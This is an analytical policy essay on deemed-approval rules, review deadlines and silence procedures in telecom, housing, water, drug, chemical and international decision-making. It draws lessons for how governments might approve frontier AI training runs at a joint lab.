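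Officials have little discretion here because the rules define a substantial change mostly in numbers. For example, a company can raise a 150-foot tower on private land by up to 20 feet, but it can't add five equipment cabinets or dig more than 30 feet outside the site. Local building and safety codes still apply. A city that misses the deadline loses little, because it had little power to refuse anyway. A joint lab could treat some training runs the same way, such as those that repeat an approved run with changes below set limits.

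Local governments argued in the *Montgomery County* case that the federal government was forcing them to issue permits, which the US Constitution forbids. The court disagreed. Federal law grants the permit by default, Duncan wrote, so the local authority doesn't have to do anything.

Companies and cities then argued about when the 60 days began. The FCC had not defined the date on which a company "submitted" a request, and industry groups said the resulting disputes delayed construction, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). The FCC ruled in 2020 that the 60 days start once the company has taken the first step the authority requires and has shown in writing that the change qualifies. A federal appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 2024.

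They also argue about which changes qualify for the fast procedure. Some towers are disguised as trees, and a change that spoils the disguise doesn't qualify. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), a set of proposals for wireless permits, would let a tower disguised as a pine rise above the real trees around it if a reasonable person would still find the disguise effective. Some local governments regain control by issuing permits that expire, then imposing new conditions at renewal on equipment they previously had to approve.

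In 2018 the FCC gave local authorities 60 days to decide on a small cell antenna on an existing structure and 90 days for one that needs a new structure. An authority that misses the deadline is presumed to have blocked service unlawfully, and the company can sue. The FCC saw some merit in deemed approval but did not adopt it, because it expected the threat of court orders to be enough. Phone companies challenged that choice, and cities challenged the deadlines. An appeals court upheld both in 2020, emphasising that the deadlines "only create presumptions", as Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) reports.

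Companies that sued have had mixed results. A federal court ordered the town of Colonie, New York, to approve AT&T's application immediately and issue all the necessary permits. A court in California agreed that Berkeley had missed its deadline but put off deciding on a remedy. Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an application as incomplete on the last day of an extended review period, and the court found that this did not violate the deadline. The FCC cites all three cases. The Cambridge case shows how easily an authority can avoid missing a deadline by rejecting an application just before time runs out.

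Many states have passed stricter laws. NATOA (2021), an association of local telecoms officials, counted at least 28 states with small-cell laws and objected that some of them let work proceed even if the city has not found it safe. The objection is reasonable because installing a small cell can involve digging up a street, though NATOA represents the officials who lose power under these laws. A federal appeals court held in August 2025 that a local authority in Virginia loses its power to decide if it misses the deadline.

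Nobody seems to have measured how either rule affected construction. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, says the number of small cells has grown by 110% since 2018 and credits the FCC's reforms. But in those years phone companies were also building 5G networks, which need many more small antennas. The reforms also limited local fees. Even if the reforms caused all of the growth, they did so without deemed approval. In 2025 the FCC was still asking the public whether the deadlines had reduced litigation, which suggests it had no good figures of its own.

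The FCC also asked whether to add deemed approval after all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wants it for every wireless deadline, and wants the company's own notice to count as a valid permit. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reported in August that the FCC aimed to have final rules take effect on 2 November. The FCC does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

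A separate FCC proposal from June 2026 covers cables along public roads. It would give local authorities 120 days from a company's first application to act on all the permits for a project. Review times currently vary widely. Leawood, Kansas, handles complete applications in one or two business days, while a fibre company says that Los Angeles takes nine months on average for underground installations. T-Mobile described a city in Ohio where 70 people in 13 departments review each application. A single deadline for all the permits would give those departments a reason to work in parallel. An AI law that required several agencies to test a model could also set a single deadline for all of them.

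The FCC chose 120 days as the point at which delay can be presumed to make companies cancel or shrink their projects, not as the time a review should take. Companies wanted the clock to start when they submitted an application, while some local governments wanted it to start only when the application was complete. Local governments also blamed applicants for some of the delays. When the internet provider Intrepid complained about slow permits, local authorities in Minnesota replied that the company had taken months to complete an application.

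Lightfoot (2026), in *FCC Proposal Could Reshape How Cities Manage Wireline Deployment*, points out that the proposal does not include automatic approval. Instead, a company would get a presumption that it could use before the FCC or in court. The FCC already has a compromise for cable television. If a local authority misses its 90- or 180-day deadline, a new cable company receives an interim franchise and can start serving customers until the authority makes its final decision.

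### Housing in California

California passed its Permit Streamlining Act in 1977 to speed up decisions on building projects. A city has 30 days to tell a developer whether an application is complete, and if it doesn't reply, the application counts as complete. If the city then misses a further deadline to approve or reject the project, the project counts as approved.

But the clock for the decision usually starts only when the city finishes its environmental review. The city then has 60 days if it found that the project needed no full study, and up to 180 days if it did one. State environmental law also sets a deadline for the review, generally a year for a full study, but the project isn't approved if the city misses that deadline. A developer stuck in an unfinished review could sue to make the city finish it but could not claim a permit.

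Neighbours also have a right to be told about a project before it is approved. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), a state appeals court held that a project could not be approved by silence unless the public notice had warned that this might happen. Developers can publish the notice themselves if the city doesn't, but they must tell the city first, which reminds officials of the deadline.

The act also bans protective denials, in which a city rejects a project to meet the deadline. The city must give some other reason for a rejection, but this is hard to enforce because a planner who is short of time can usually find one.

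Some cities were still slow to approve housing under the act. In 2023 California's housing department reported that San Francisco took an average of 523 days to approve a housing project and another 605 to issue building permits.

Since 2024, a city that refuses to finish the environmental review for certain urban housing projects can be treated as having unlawfully rejected them. In June 2025 the legislature exempted many urban housing projects from the review. The city must decide on these projects within 30 days of finishing its consultation with Native American tribes, so deemed approval is now much easier to obtain. Another 2025 law lets the developer of a small residential building hire a private architect or engineer to check the plans if the city takes more than 30 days, though the city still issues the permit. Similarly, a government whose AI evaluators fall behind could let a lab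 hire an approved outside evaluator.

### Tacit approval in Europe

Article 13 of the EU's services directive makes deemed approval the default for permits to provide services, such as running a hotel. A member state can choose a different rule if an overriding public interest, which can include the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies it. Governments have used this exception widely.

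France went further than the directive required. Until 2013, two months of silence from a French authority generally meant refusal. A law passed that November reversed the rule, starting in 2014 for national authorities and in 2015 for local ones. The law excluded requests for money, and it let the government exclude other procedures to protect national security, public order or constitutional principles, or to meet international obligations. The government could also make exceptions for good administration, a ground that could cover almost any procedure.

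A 2015 French Senate report by Hugues Portelli and Jean-Pierre Sueur found that the rule of treating silence as approval applied to only about 1,200 of some 3,600 procedures. An applicant who hears nothing has to check an official list to find out whether the request was approved or refused. Applicants can ask for a certificate of tacit approval, but they have to get it from the authority that failed to answer.

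Countries also differ on whether silence can approve a request that officials should have refused. Under Spanish law, silence cannot give anyone a right to build in breach of planning rules, so a builder who hears nothing has to judge whether the plans are lawful. Italy's Council of State, however, held in 2022 that silence can approve even an unlawful application, although the authority can annul the approval for a limited time afterwards. The Italian rule gives applicants more certainty but makes an official's lapse more serious.

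The Netherlands stopped treating silence as approval for ordinary building and environmental permits when a new planning law took effect in January 2024. A Dutch authority that misses its deadline can instead owe the applicant a daily penalty, but the total is less than €2,000. That might embarrass local officials, but it would not deter a government that wanted to delay a frontier model.

Permits for frontier AI would probably fall under the exceptions in most of these systems. The French law, for instance, would let the government exclude them on national-security grounds. Legislatures have generally let silence count as approval only when a mistake would be tolerable.

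### When a state loses its say over water

Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act gives states a say over projects that need a federal licence, such as a dam or a pipeline that crosses a river. The company must ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or attach conditions, which become part of the licence. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, at most a year after receiving the request, it waives its right to do either.

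If a state misses the deadline, the federal agency still has to approve the project, so only one of two vetoes is lost. But licences for hydropower dams usually last 30 to 50 years, and the state may have to wait that long for another chance to set conditions.

New York tried to delay the start of its one-year review period. It received a request for a gas pipeline in November 2015, considered it incomplete until the following August, and refused it in August 2017. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the year had begun when the request arrived, so the state had waived its authority to decide. In another pipeline case, New York and the company had agreed to move the official date of receipt by about five weeks. The same court held in 2021 that they could not extend the deadline by agreement.

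A more common method was to withdraw and refile. PacifiCorp, a power company, ran several dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its federal licence expired in 2006, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let it keep operating on annual extensions while it sought a new one. Each year, before the states' deadline passed, PacifiCorp withdrew its request for certification and submitted the same one again. In 2010 the company and both states made this practice part of a settlement meant to lead to the dams' removal.

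The arrangement suited its parties because PacifiCorp could keep running the dams without the expensive changes a new licence would probably have required, and the states kept their say. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, had not joined the settlement and was left with dams operating under outdated conditions.

In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the tribe. It ruled that California and Oregon had waived their right to rule on certification by using an agreement to refile the same request year after year to avoid the deadline. Delays were common beyond the Klamath too. Of 43 licence applications before FERC at the time, 27 were waiting for a state's certification, and four of those had been pending for more than a decade.

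FERC then found that states had waived their authority in several other cases, but in 2022 an appeals court overturned three of its findings against California. The state had accepted the refilings in those cases, but FERC had not shown that the state had arranged them with the applicants. A state can therefore still benefit from refiling if the applicant appears to have chosen it.

States can also protect their say by denying a request. California twice refused requests from two irrigation districts "without prejudice", meaning that they could apply again. The districts argued that the refusals were not real decisions because the state had not judged whether the projects met water-quality standards. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the court that had decided *Hoopa Valley* held that the refusals counted as action, so the state had kept its say.

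The one-year limit can therefore turn into a series of annual refusals, although the applicant can challenge each one. Unless the charter limited the grounds for refusal, a member of a joint lab could similarly obstruct a training run by refusing every request as incomplete just before the deadline.

### Starting a clinical trial

US rules on testing new drugs are the closest existing model for government permission to start an experiment. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA orders the company to delay or stop it, which is called a clinical hold.

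If the FDA does not reply within the 30 days, the company can proceed, but the FDA has not found the drug safe or effective. The company also needs approval from an ethics committee, usually at the hospital or university running the trial. The committee's silence does not count as approval, so an independent body has always agreed to the experiment, even if the FDA has not replied.

The wait applies to the first application for a drug. After that, the company can start further trials under the same application once it has sent the plan to the FDA and the ethics committee has approved it. A similar rule for AI might require a lab to wait once for a research programme and then only give notice of each later training run. The lab would need to apply again if it changed its methods or greatly increased the computing power.

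Thirty days is short, but most of the work happens earlier. Companies spend months or years on laboratory and animal tests, and many meet FDA staff before they apply. As in European merger review, the deadline does not limit those early discussions. But a drug company can file without the FDA's agreement, and the FDA can't delay the start of the 30 days by asking for a better draft.

The FDA can impose a hold during the 30 days or at any time afterwards. For a first trial in people, the permitted grounds include:

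- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- investigators who are not qualified to run the trial;
- misleading or seriously incomplete information for those investigators;
- too little information in the application to assess the risks.

For later and larger trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly can't answer the trial's question. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, it must try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold on the trial. It can give the order by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days.

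During a hold on a running trial, the company can't recruit new participants, and existing ones normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, the FDA has 30 days to respond. If it misses this deadline, the hold stays in place, even though a new trial can start without a response from the FDA.

Holds are fairly uncommon. Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug applications*, found that the FDA's drug centre put about 9% of new applications on hold in one year. Most companies could therefore plan to start after 30 days, which makes the rule useful even when the FDA answers on time. China adopted a similar rule in 2018, with a 60-working-day period.

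The power to stop a trial later does not always prevent harm. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The FDA had the power to stop the trial before he died but did not know enough to use it. In January 2000, after inspectors found serious violations, the agency put all human trials at the university's gene-therapy institute on hold.

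If a joint lab used this model, a member government could not block a training run just by not replying. To stop the run, the government would have to order a hold and explain it in writing. Reviewers could also let a run begin and halt it if tests partway through showed dangerous abilities.

The weak point would be the rule that allows a hold when there is too little information to assess the risks. Drug reviewers can point to a missing animal study that everyone in the field would expect. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a hostile government could almost always call the file inadequate. It could then keep the hold in place by never accepting the lab's answers.

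The risks also fall on different people. Early drug trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, whereas a dangerous model stolen during training could harm people who had not agreed to the risk. Halting the run would not recover the stolen copy. A developer might also start using a partly trained model internally, so the government would have to specify whether permission to train covered that use.

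The FDA's default applies only to experiments. A company that wants to sell the finished drug has to wait for an actual approval, even if the FDA misses its target date.

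## Do deadlines make safety decisions worse?

Deadlines probably make some safety decisions worse, but researchers disagree about how much. Most of the evidence comes from the FDA, which has worked to target dates for approving new drugs since 1992. Approvals bunch just before those dates, and a group led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard found that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA officials say the link disappears when they use better data. US chemicals law offers a different test, because in 2016 Congress abolished a rule that let companies proceed if the regulator ran out of time. Companies then waited much longer, partly because of this change.

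### How agencies respond to deadlines

The law professors Gersen and O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that deadlines make US agencies only modestly faster. In a later letter to the White House budget office, they reported that between 1995 and 2008 agencies took an average of 487 days to finalize a significant proposed rule with a deadline and 508 days without one. For routine rules, the averages were 311 and 395 days. These figures leave out rules that agencies never finished, so they don't show whether deadlines helped agencies finish more rules.

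Agencies often miss deadlines when they face little penalty for doing so. R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* estimates that agencies met fewer than half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, missing more than 1,400. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set.

A deadline that works may take staff away from other work. As Gersen and O'Connell explain, when resources are limited, deadlines shift them from work without a deadline to work with one. Suppose an AI agency has six biosecurity specialists and 30 days to review each new model, but no deadline for checking models already in use. In a busy month, all six will work on the new models, and a warning about an old one will wait. Something similar happened at the FDA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported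 in 2002 that drug reviews were taking up a growing share of the FDA's resources, leaving a smaller share for its other work.

Agencies may also skip steps. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines were associated with more "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public can comment. Many courts excuse an agency that skipped a required procedure to meet a statutory deadline, and some examine its decision less closely.

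Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why officials might accept a worse decision to finish on time. A missed deadline is easy to see, and Congress can quickly punish the agency by cutting its funds, whereas the damage from a bad decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

### The FDA's target dates

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help the FDA hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs by a target date. The target is six months for priority drugs, which may significantly improve on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was originally 12 months, then ten after 1997.

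No law requires the FDA to meet the target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency is still under pressure to meet it, because repeatedly missing its targets could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't account for the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

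Reviewers have the most reason to hurry just before the target date, and less right after it. A standard drug that the FDA approves on the last day of month ten counts as on time, but after that day it can no longer help the agency meet its annual goal. Officials can also meet the date by turning down the application, which often sends it back to the company for more work.

### Are drugs approved at the last minute more dangerous?

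Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first major study of this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They looked at drugs with new active ingredients submitted since the fee programme began, and compared those the FDA approved in the two months before the target date with those it approved earlier or later.

The last-minute drugs had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. Their manufacturers were also more likely to stop selling at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet. The estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

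Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter's team corrected its data but stood by its main conclusion.

The 2012 follow-up has much stronger evidence on timing. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month target, approval in month six was about eight times as likely as in month four and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the fee programme, there was no peak in month six.

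Approvals of standard drugs followed the same pattern, peaking in month 12 under the 12-month target. When the target became ten months, a new peak appeared in month ten, although the drop in the following two months was not statistically significant. The peak's move is hard to explain unless the target caused it.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year of submission. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

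| Later problem | Last-minute drugs compared with others | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (drugs approved after 1995) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 2% of the other drugs were unsafe enough to be withdrawn, the central estimate would imply about 12% for the last-minute drugs, but the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to almost 40%.

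Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing does the most harm at the end of the review, when officials settle the label and consult outside advisers. Doctors rely on the label to learn who should not take the drug and what side effects to watch for, so a hasty label can make a useful drug dangerous. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had to rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Drugs approved at the last minute may have been the least likely to do so, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of the paper's two models.

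Another possibility is that last-minute drugs were harder cases. Reviewers can finish an easy approval early but may argue about a doubtful drug until the deadline forces them to decide. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching last-minute drugs to similar ones approved at other times, though they acknowledge that matching can't account for unrecorded differences. In their favour, the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest.

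On the FDA's side, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Companies seldom withdraw a drug for safety reasons, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. It is well established that approvals bunch around deadlines, and plausible but unproven that the drugs approved then are more dangerous.

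### Why other studies found that speed was safe

Several researchers have studied the separate question of whether faster reviews are more dangerous. *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no association between the length of a review and later adverse events, after controlling for factors such as how novel the drug was and how soon it reached the United States after its launch elsewhere.

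But a last-minute review can still be a long one. A standard drug approved in month ten, close to its deadline, has been under review twice as long as one approved in month five. Short reviews could therefore be safe on average even if reviews that end in a rush are not.

The evidence on speed also conflicts. The economist Mary Olson found in 2008 that faster drug reviews were linked to more serious adverse reactions. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, adds that this risk must be weighed against the drugs' benefits.

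Regulators can also save time by giving a project more attention. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme offers developers of promising drugs early and intensive advice. Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that it shortened clinical development by 23% without a detectable loss of safety. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) treats research of this kind as relevant to balancing speed and safety. Extra staff time probably explains the programme's results better than a deadline would.

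Other economists accept that faster access may harm some patients and ask whether the benefits outweigh the harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the fee programme's faster approvals saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn cost no more than about 56,000. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimated a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

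A single drug could overturn these results. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, a few days before its six-month target, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The estimate of lost life-years relied on reports to the FDA from doctors, patients and companies, who fail to report most adverse events. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead used a large health insurer's medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

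If 44% of those cases were fatal and each death cost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost years, over ten times the supposed maximum for all the withdrawn drugs together. A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. It is also unclear whether a longer review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Still, the example shows that one mistake can erase all the gains of a faster system that has looked beneficial for years.

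Later safety warnings are hard to interpret too. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) discusses evidence that drugs on the FDA's expedited pathways needed more safety changes to their labels. The changes could mean that reviewers hurried and missed problems, or that monitoring after approval was working well.

### Officials rush without formal deadlines too

Removing formal deadlines might not stop last-minute decisions. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, although the researchers knew of no regulator with a formal year-end quota. December accounts for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in their sample from Europe and East Asia. Approvals also rise at the ends of months and before major holidays. They rise in the week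 before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved in other months. The gap was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. Cohen and colleagues think this happens because officials try to finish pending reviews before the new year.

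The economists also tested less worrying explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications to get a December review. Popular drugs produce more reports because more people take them, but the American results held when the economists controlled for market size. The study is still observational, so drugs approved in December may differ in some way the data don't capture.

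Cohen and colleagues estimate that this rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. They don't conclude that the public is worse off overall, because they couldn't measure how many patients the extra approvals helped. The rush might do some good if regulators are too cautious for most of the year, but in that case they should relax their standards all year, not just before a holiday. One of the researchers' suggestions is a "holding tank", in which regulators would re-examine December's approvals in January before the drugs go on sale.

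Staff at an AI agency without review deadlines might still rush to finish reviews before a political summit, a budget hearing or the summer break, and applicants would have less warning than with a published date.

### What happened when chemicals lost their default

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could generally start production when that period ended unless the EPA had intervened. The agency could extend the period to 180 days for good cause.

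The EPA screened all the notices but made formal safety findings on only about a fifth of them. The GAO reported in 2005 that reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals companies had submitted. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA therefore had to find a reason for concern within a few months, often by comparing the chemical with similar ones it knew more about.

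Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now make a finding about the risks of every new chemical before the company can start production. The 90-day limit remains, but if the EPA misses it, the agency must still finish the review, and the company usually gets only a refund of its fee while it waits.

The waits soon grew. The EPA restarted the review period for notices that were already pending, and by January 2017 it had a backlog of more than 600, about twice its normal workload. In August 2017 it announced that the workload was back to normal, but the delays returned. In 2023 the GAO found that since 2017 the EPA had completed fewer than one in ten new-chemical reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the EPA counted more than 504 new chemicals with overdue reviews. It promised to add more than 130 specialists to work on these and on a much larger backlog of pesticide reviews.

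Companies can also agree to suspend the review period, for much the same reasons that they refile at CFIUS.

The 2016 law changed more than the default. The EPA had made formal findings on about a fifth of notices, and now it had to make them on all. Reviewers also had to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, even ones the company did not plan. At the same time, Congress gave the EPA deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market, and that work needed many of the same toxicologists. The agency's budget for chemicals hardly grew in the first few years. In 2023 the GAO also blamed poor workforce planning, which has little to do with what happens when a deadline passes.

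The new legal requirements were probably the main cause of the backlog. The best evidence is its growth in the first seven months, when staffing is unlikely to have changed enough to explain it. The effect of losing the default is harder to separate from the effect of the extra duties. If Congress had added the duties but let companies proceed after 90 days, the EPA would still have lacked the staff to finish its reviews, and many of the chemicals in the backlog would have been in production before their reviews were complete. The default mainly determined whether companies waited or the public bore the risk, though the old rule also gave officials a reason to identify the most worrying chemicals quickly.

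The EPA put conditions on a much larger share of new chemicals after the change. That suggests more careful reviews, but nobody seems to have measured whether the conditions prevented illness or pollution. Some conditions may have been unnecessary, and some delayed chemicals may have been safer than those they would have replaced.

Pressure to hurry continued after the "may proceed" rule ended. EPA scientists complained that managers had pushed them to play down chemical hazards while the agency was trying to clear its backlog. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general found that three of the scientists had faced retaliation.

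The 2016 law authorised the EPA's review fees only until the end of September 2026, which gave critics of the delays a chance to seek wider changes. In January 2026, House Republicans published a draft bill intended to speed up new-chemical reviews.

### How far this applies to AI

The FDA's target dates put pressure on the agency even though missing one doesn't let a drug onto the market. A rule that let an AI lab proceed if officials missed the deadline would probably add to that pressure. Officials might approve the request too quickly, or deny it to prevent automatic approval. The drug studies can't show which is more likely, because they include only drugs that the FDA approved.

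If the damage comes from hurried labels, AI reviewers should avoid leaving the conditions of approval until the last few days. These might include limits on who can use a model, or security measures during a training run. Reviewers could discuss draft conditions with the lab halfway through the review, while there is still time to test whether they work.

Speed also depends on capacity. The FDA got money for reviewers along with its target dates, whereas the EPA got a much larger workload without enough staff. An AI law that copied the FDA's dates but not its funding would be closer to the EPA's situation. A rush of applications could also strain a small group of evaluators, since companies choose when to submit and often want to match a competitor's release. Cohen and colleagues' finding about busy Decembers suggests that reviews could become less reliable when several labs need answers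 at once.

An agency would need many years of experience to learn whether AI deadlines were causing mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs and still got very imprecise estimates. An agency that reviewed 20 frontier models a year would need almost 17 years to collect as many cases, and models would change enormously in that time.

Drug problems often take years to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites evidence that half of new black-box warnings come within seven years of a drug's launch. Some AI failures appear much sooner. The US government acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak three days after release, so reviewers might quickly learn they had missed something. But a model's role in a cyberattack or weapons project could stay secret for years.

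Giving regulators more power after approval may not make them notice problems sooner. In 2007, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to monitor approved drugs. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs in which the law made no significant difference to the overall time until the first safety action, though some actions came earlier. An AI agency that let models proceed after a deadline would therefore need enough people to keep testing them.

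None of this research examines an authority that delays on purpose. A deadline can harm a safety decision by cutting short useful work, such as testing a model or checking its security. If a joint lab's evaluators have finished their report and a member government is simply withholding its vote, a deadline for the vote does little harm to safety. The evaluators' need for enough testing time doesn't justify giving governments unlimited time to respond to the results.

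## What happens when several governments must decide together?

When several governments share a decision, the effect of a deadline depends on how the rules count a government that hasn't replied. Governments can block a proposal by staying away if silence counts against it, or push it through the same way if silence counts in favour. International organisations have mostly treated silence as consent for routine or technical matters. In the United States, two evenly split commissions let contested requests take effect without a decision, and in one case the courts could not review the result.

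### A board of ten governments

Suppose ten governments run a joint lab with one vote each, and the lab asks to start a training run. If the charter requires seven yes votes, four governments can block the run by not voting, because the other six can't reach seven. The four don't have to oppose the run openly, just as China never had to refuse Qualcomm's purchase of NXP. A deadline alone wouldn't help the lab, since it would only set the date when the request fails.

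Under a silence procedure, the run goes ahead unless a government objects by the deadline, so failing to respond doesn't block it, though a single objection does. Under the seven-vote rule, by contrast, a run could go ahead despite three votes against it.

A third possible rule approves the run unless seven governments object. Four governments that want the run can then get it approved over the objections of the other six by waiting out the deadline. A charter could end up with this rule by accident if it requires seven votes for any decision, including a refusal, and the drafters then add a clause that approves any request the board hasn't decided in time.

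The drafters could instead let four objections block the run. This gives the same result as requiring seven yes votes if every government votes yes or no, but it counts absent governments as supporters. For a board of *n* members that needs *q* yes votes, the equivalent rule lets *n* − *q* + 1 objections block a run, which here is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4.

| Votes | Seven yes votes needed | One objection blocks | Four objections block | Seven objections block |
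|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 yes, 4 silent | Blocked | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 9 yes, 1 no | Approved | Blocked | Approved | Approved |
| 4 yes, 6 no | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Approved |
| 1 yes, 3 no, 6 silent | Blocked | Blocked | Approved | Approved |

The last row shows a weakness of the four-objection rule. If most governments are not paying attention, a run can go ahead with one supporter and three opponents. A charter could prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of yes votes.

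### Silence procedures in NATO and the EU

NATO makes all its decisions by consensus, although its founding treaty doesn't mention the rule, according to *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper from the Swedish defence research agency FOI. Consensus means that no member objects, so a government can let a decision pass without voting for it.

If some ambassadors don't yet have instructions from their governments, NATO's secretary general or a committee chair can circulate a draft with a deadline. The draft passes unless a member objects in writing by then, which diplomats call "breaking silence". If a member does object, the draft normally goes back for more negotiation.

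This can help a reluctant government avoid a confrontation. The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that opponents of a measure don't have to argue with their allies. It gives the example of Greece, which was deeply uncomfortable with NATO's war over Kosovo but chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act. If NATO had required a yes vote from every member, Greece would have had to endorse the war or block it. A member of a joint lab might likewise let a training run go ahead despite its doubts, even if it couldn't defend a yes vote at home.

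A silence procedure can't stop a government from blocking a decision if it is willing to object openly. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium broke silence by objecting to a NATO proposal to plan Turkey's defence before the Iraq war. The deadline had at least made them oppose the plan openly. NATO reached agreement six days after they objected by moving the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, where Germany and Belgium dropped their opposition. This solution depended on a second committee with different members, which a joint lab might not have.

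The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, treats silence as agreement on more routine business. In a July 2026 notice, *Simplified written procedure*, its presidency proposed using this procedure to approve replies to questions from members of the European Parliament. *Rules of procedure of the Council* explains that when the Council replaced its 2004 rules, it changed its written procedures to speed up these replies, appointments to two advisory committees and requests for other bodies' opinions. The EU needs unanimous agreement to admit a new member or revise its treaties.

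### Tacit acceptance of shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began treating silence as acceptance because governments were slow to accept amendments formally. Amendments to its early conventions usually took effect only after two thirds of the member states had formally accepted them. IMO explains that as more states joined a convention, an amendment could need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed. Governments had planned to keep a 1960 convention on ship safety up to date with regular amendments, but the procedure didn't work well, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*.

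IMO's founding convention still uses the old method. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an amendment giving one of IMO's committees a formal place in the convention took 17 years, from 1991 to 2008, and another set of amendments took nine, from 1993 to 2002. i-law still lists a set from December 2021 as not in force. A government that has no objection to such a change may still take years to get it through its ministries and parliament.

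The 1974 version of SOLAS, the ship-safety convention, introduced tacit acceptance. Under this procedure, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless an agreed number of states object first, and governments have updated the convention many times since, according to Arctic Portal's *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*.

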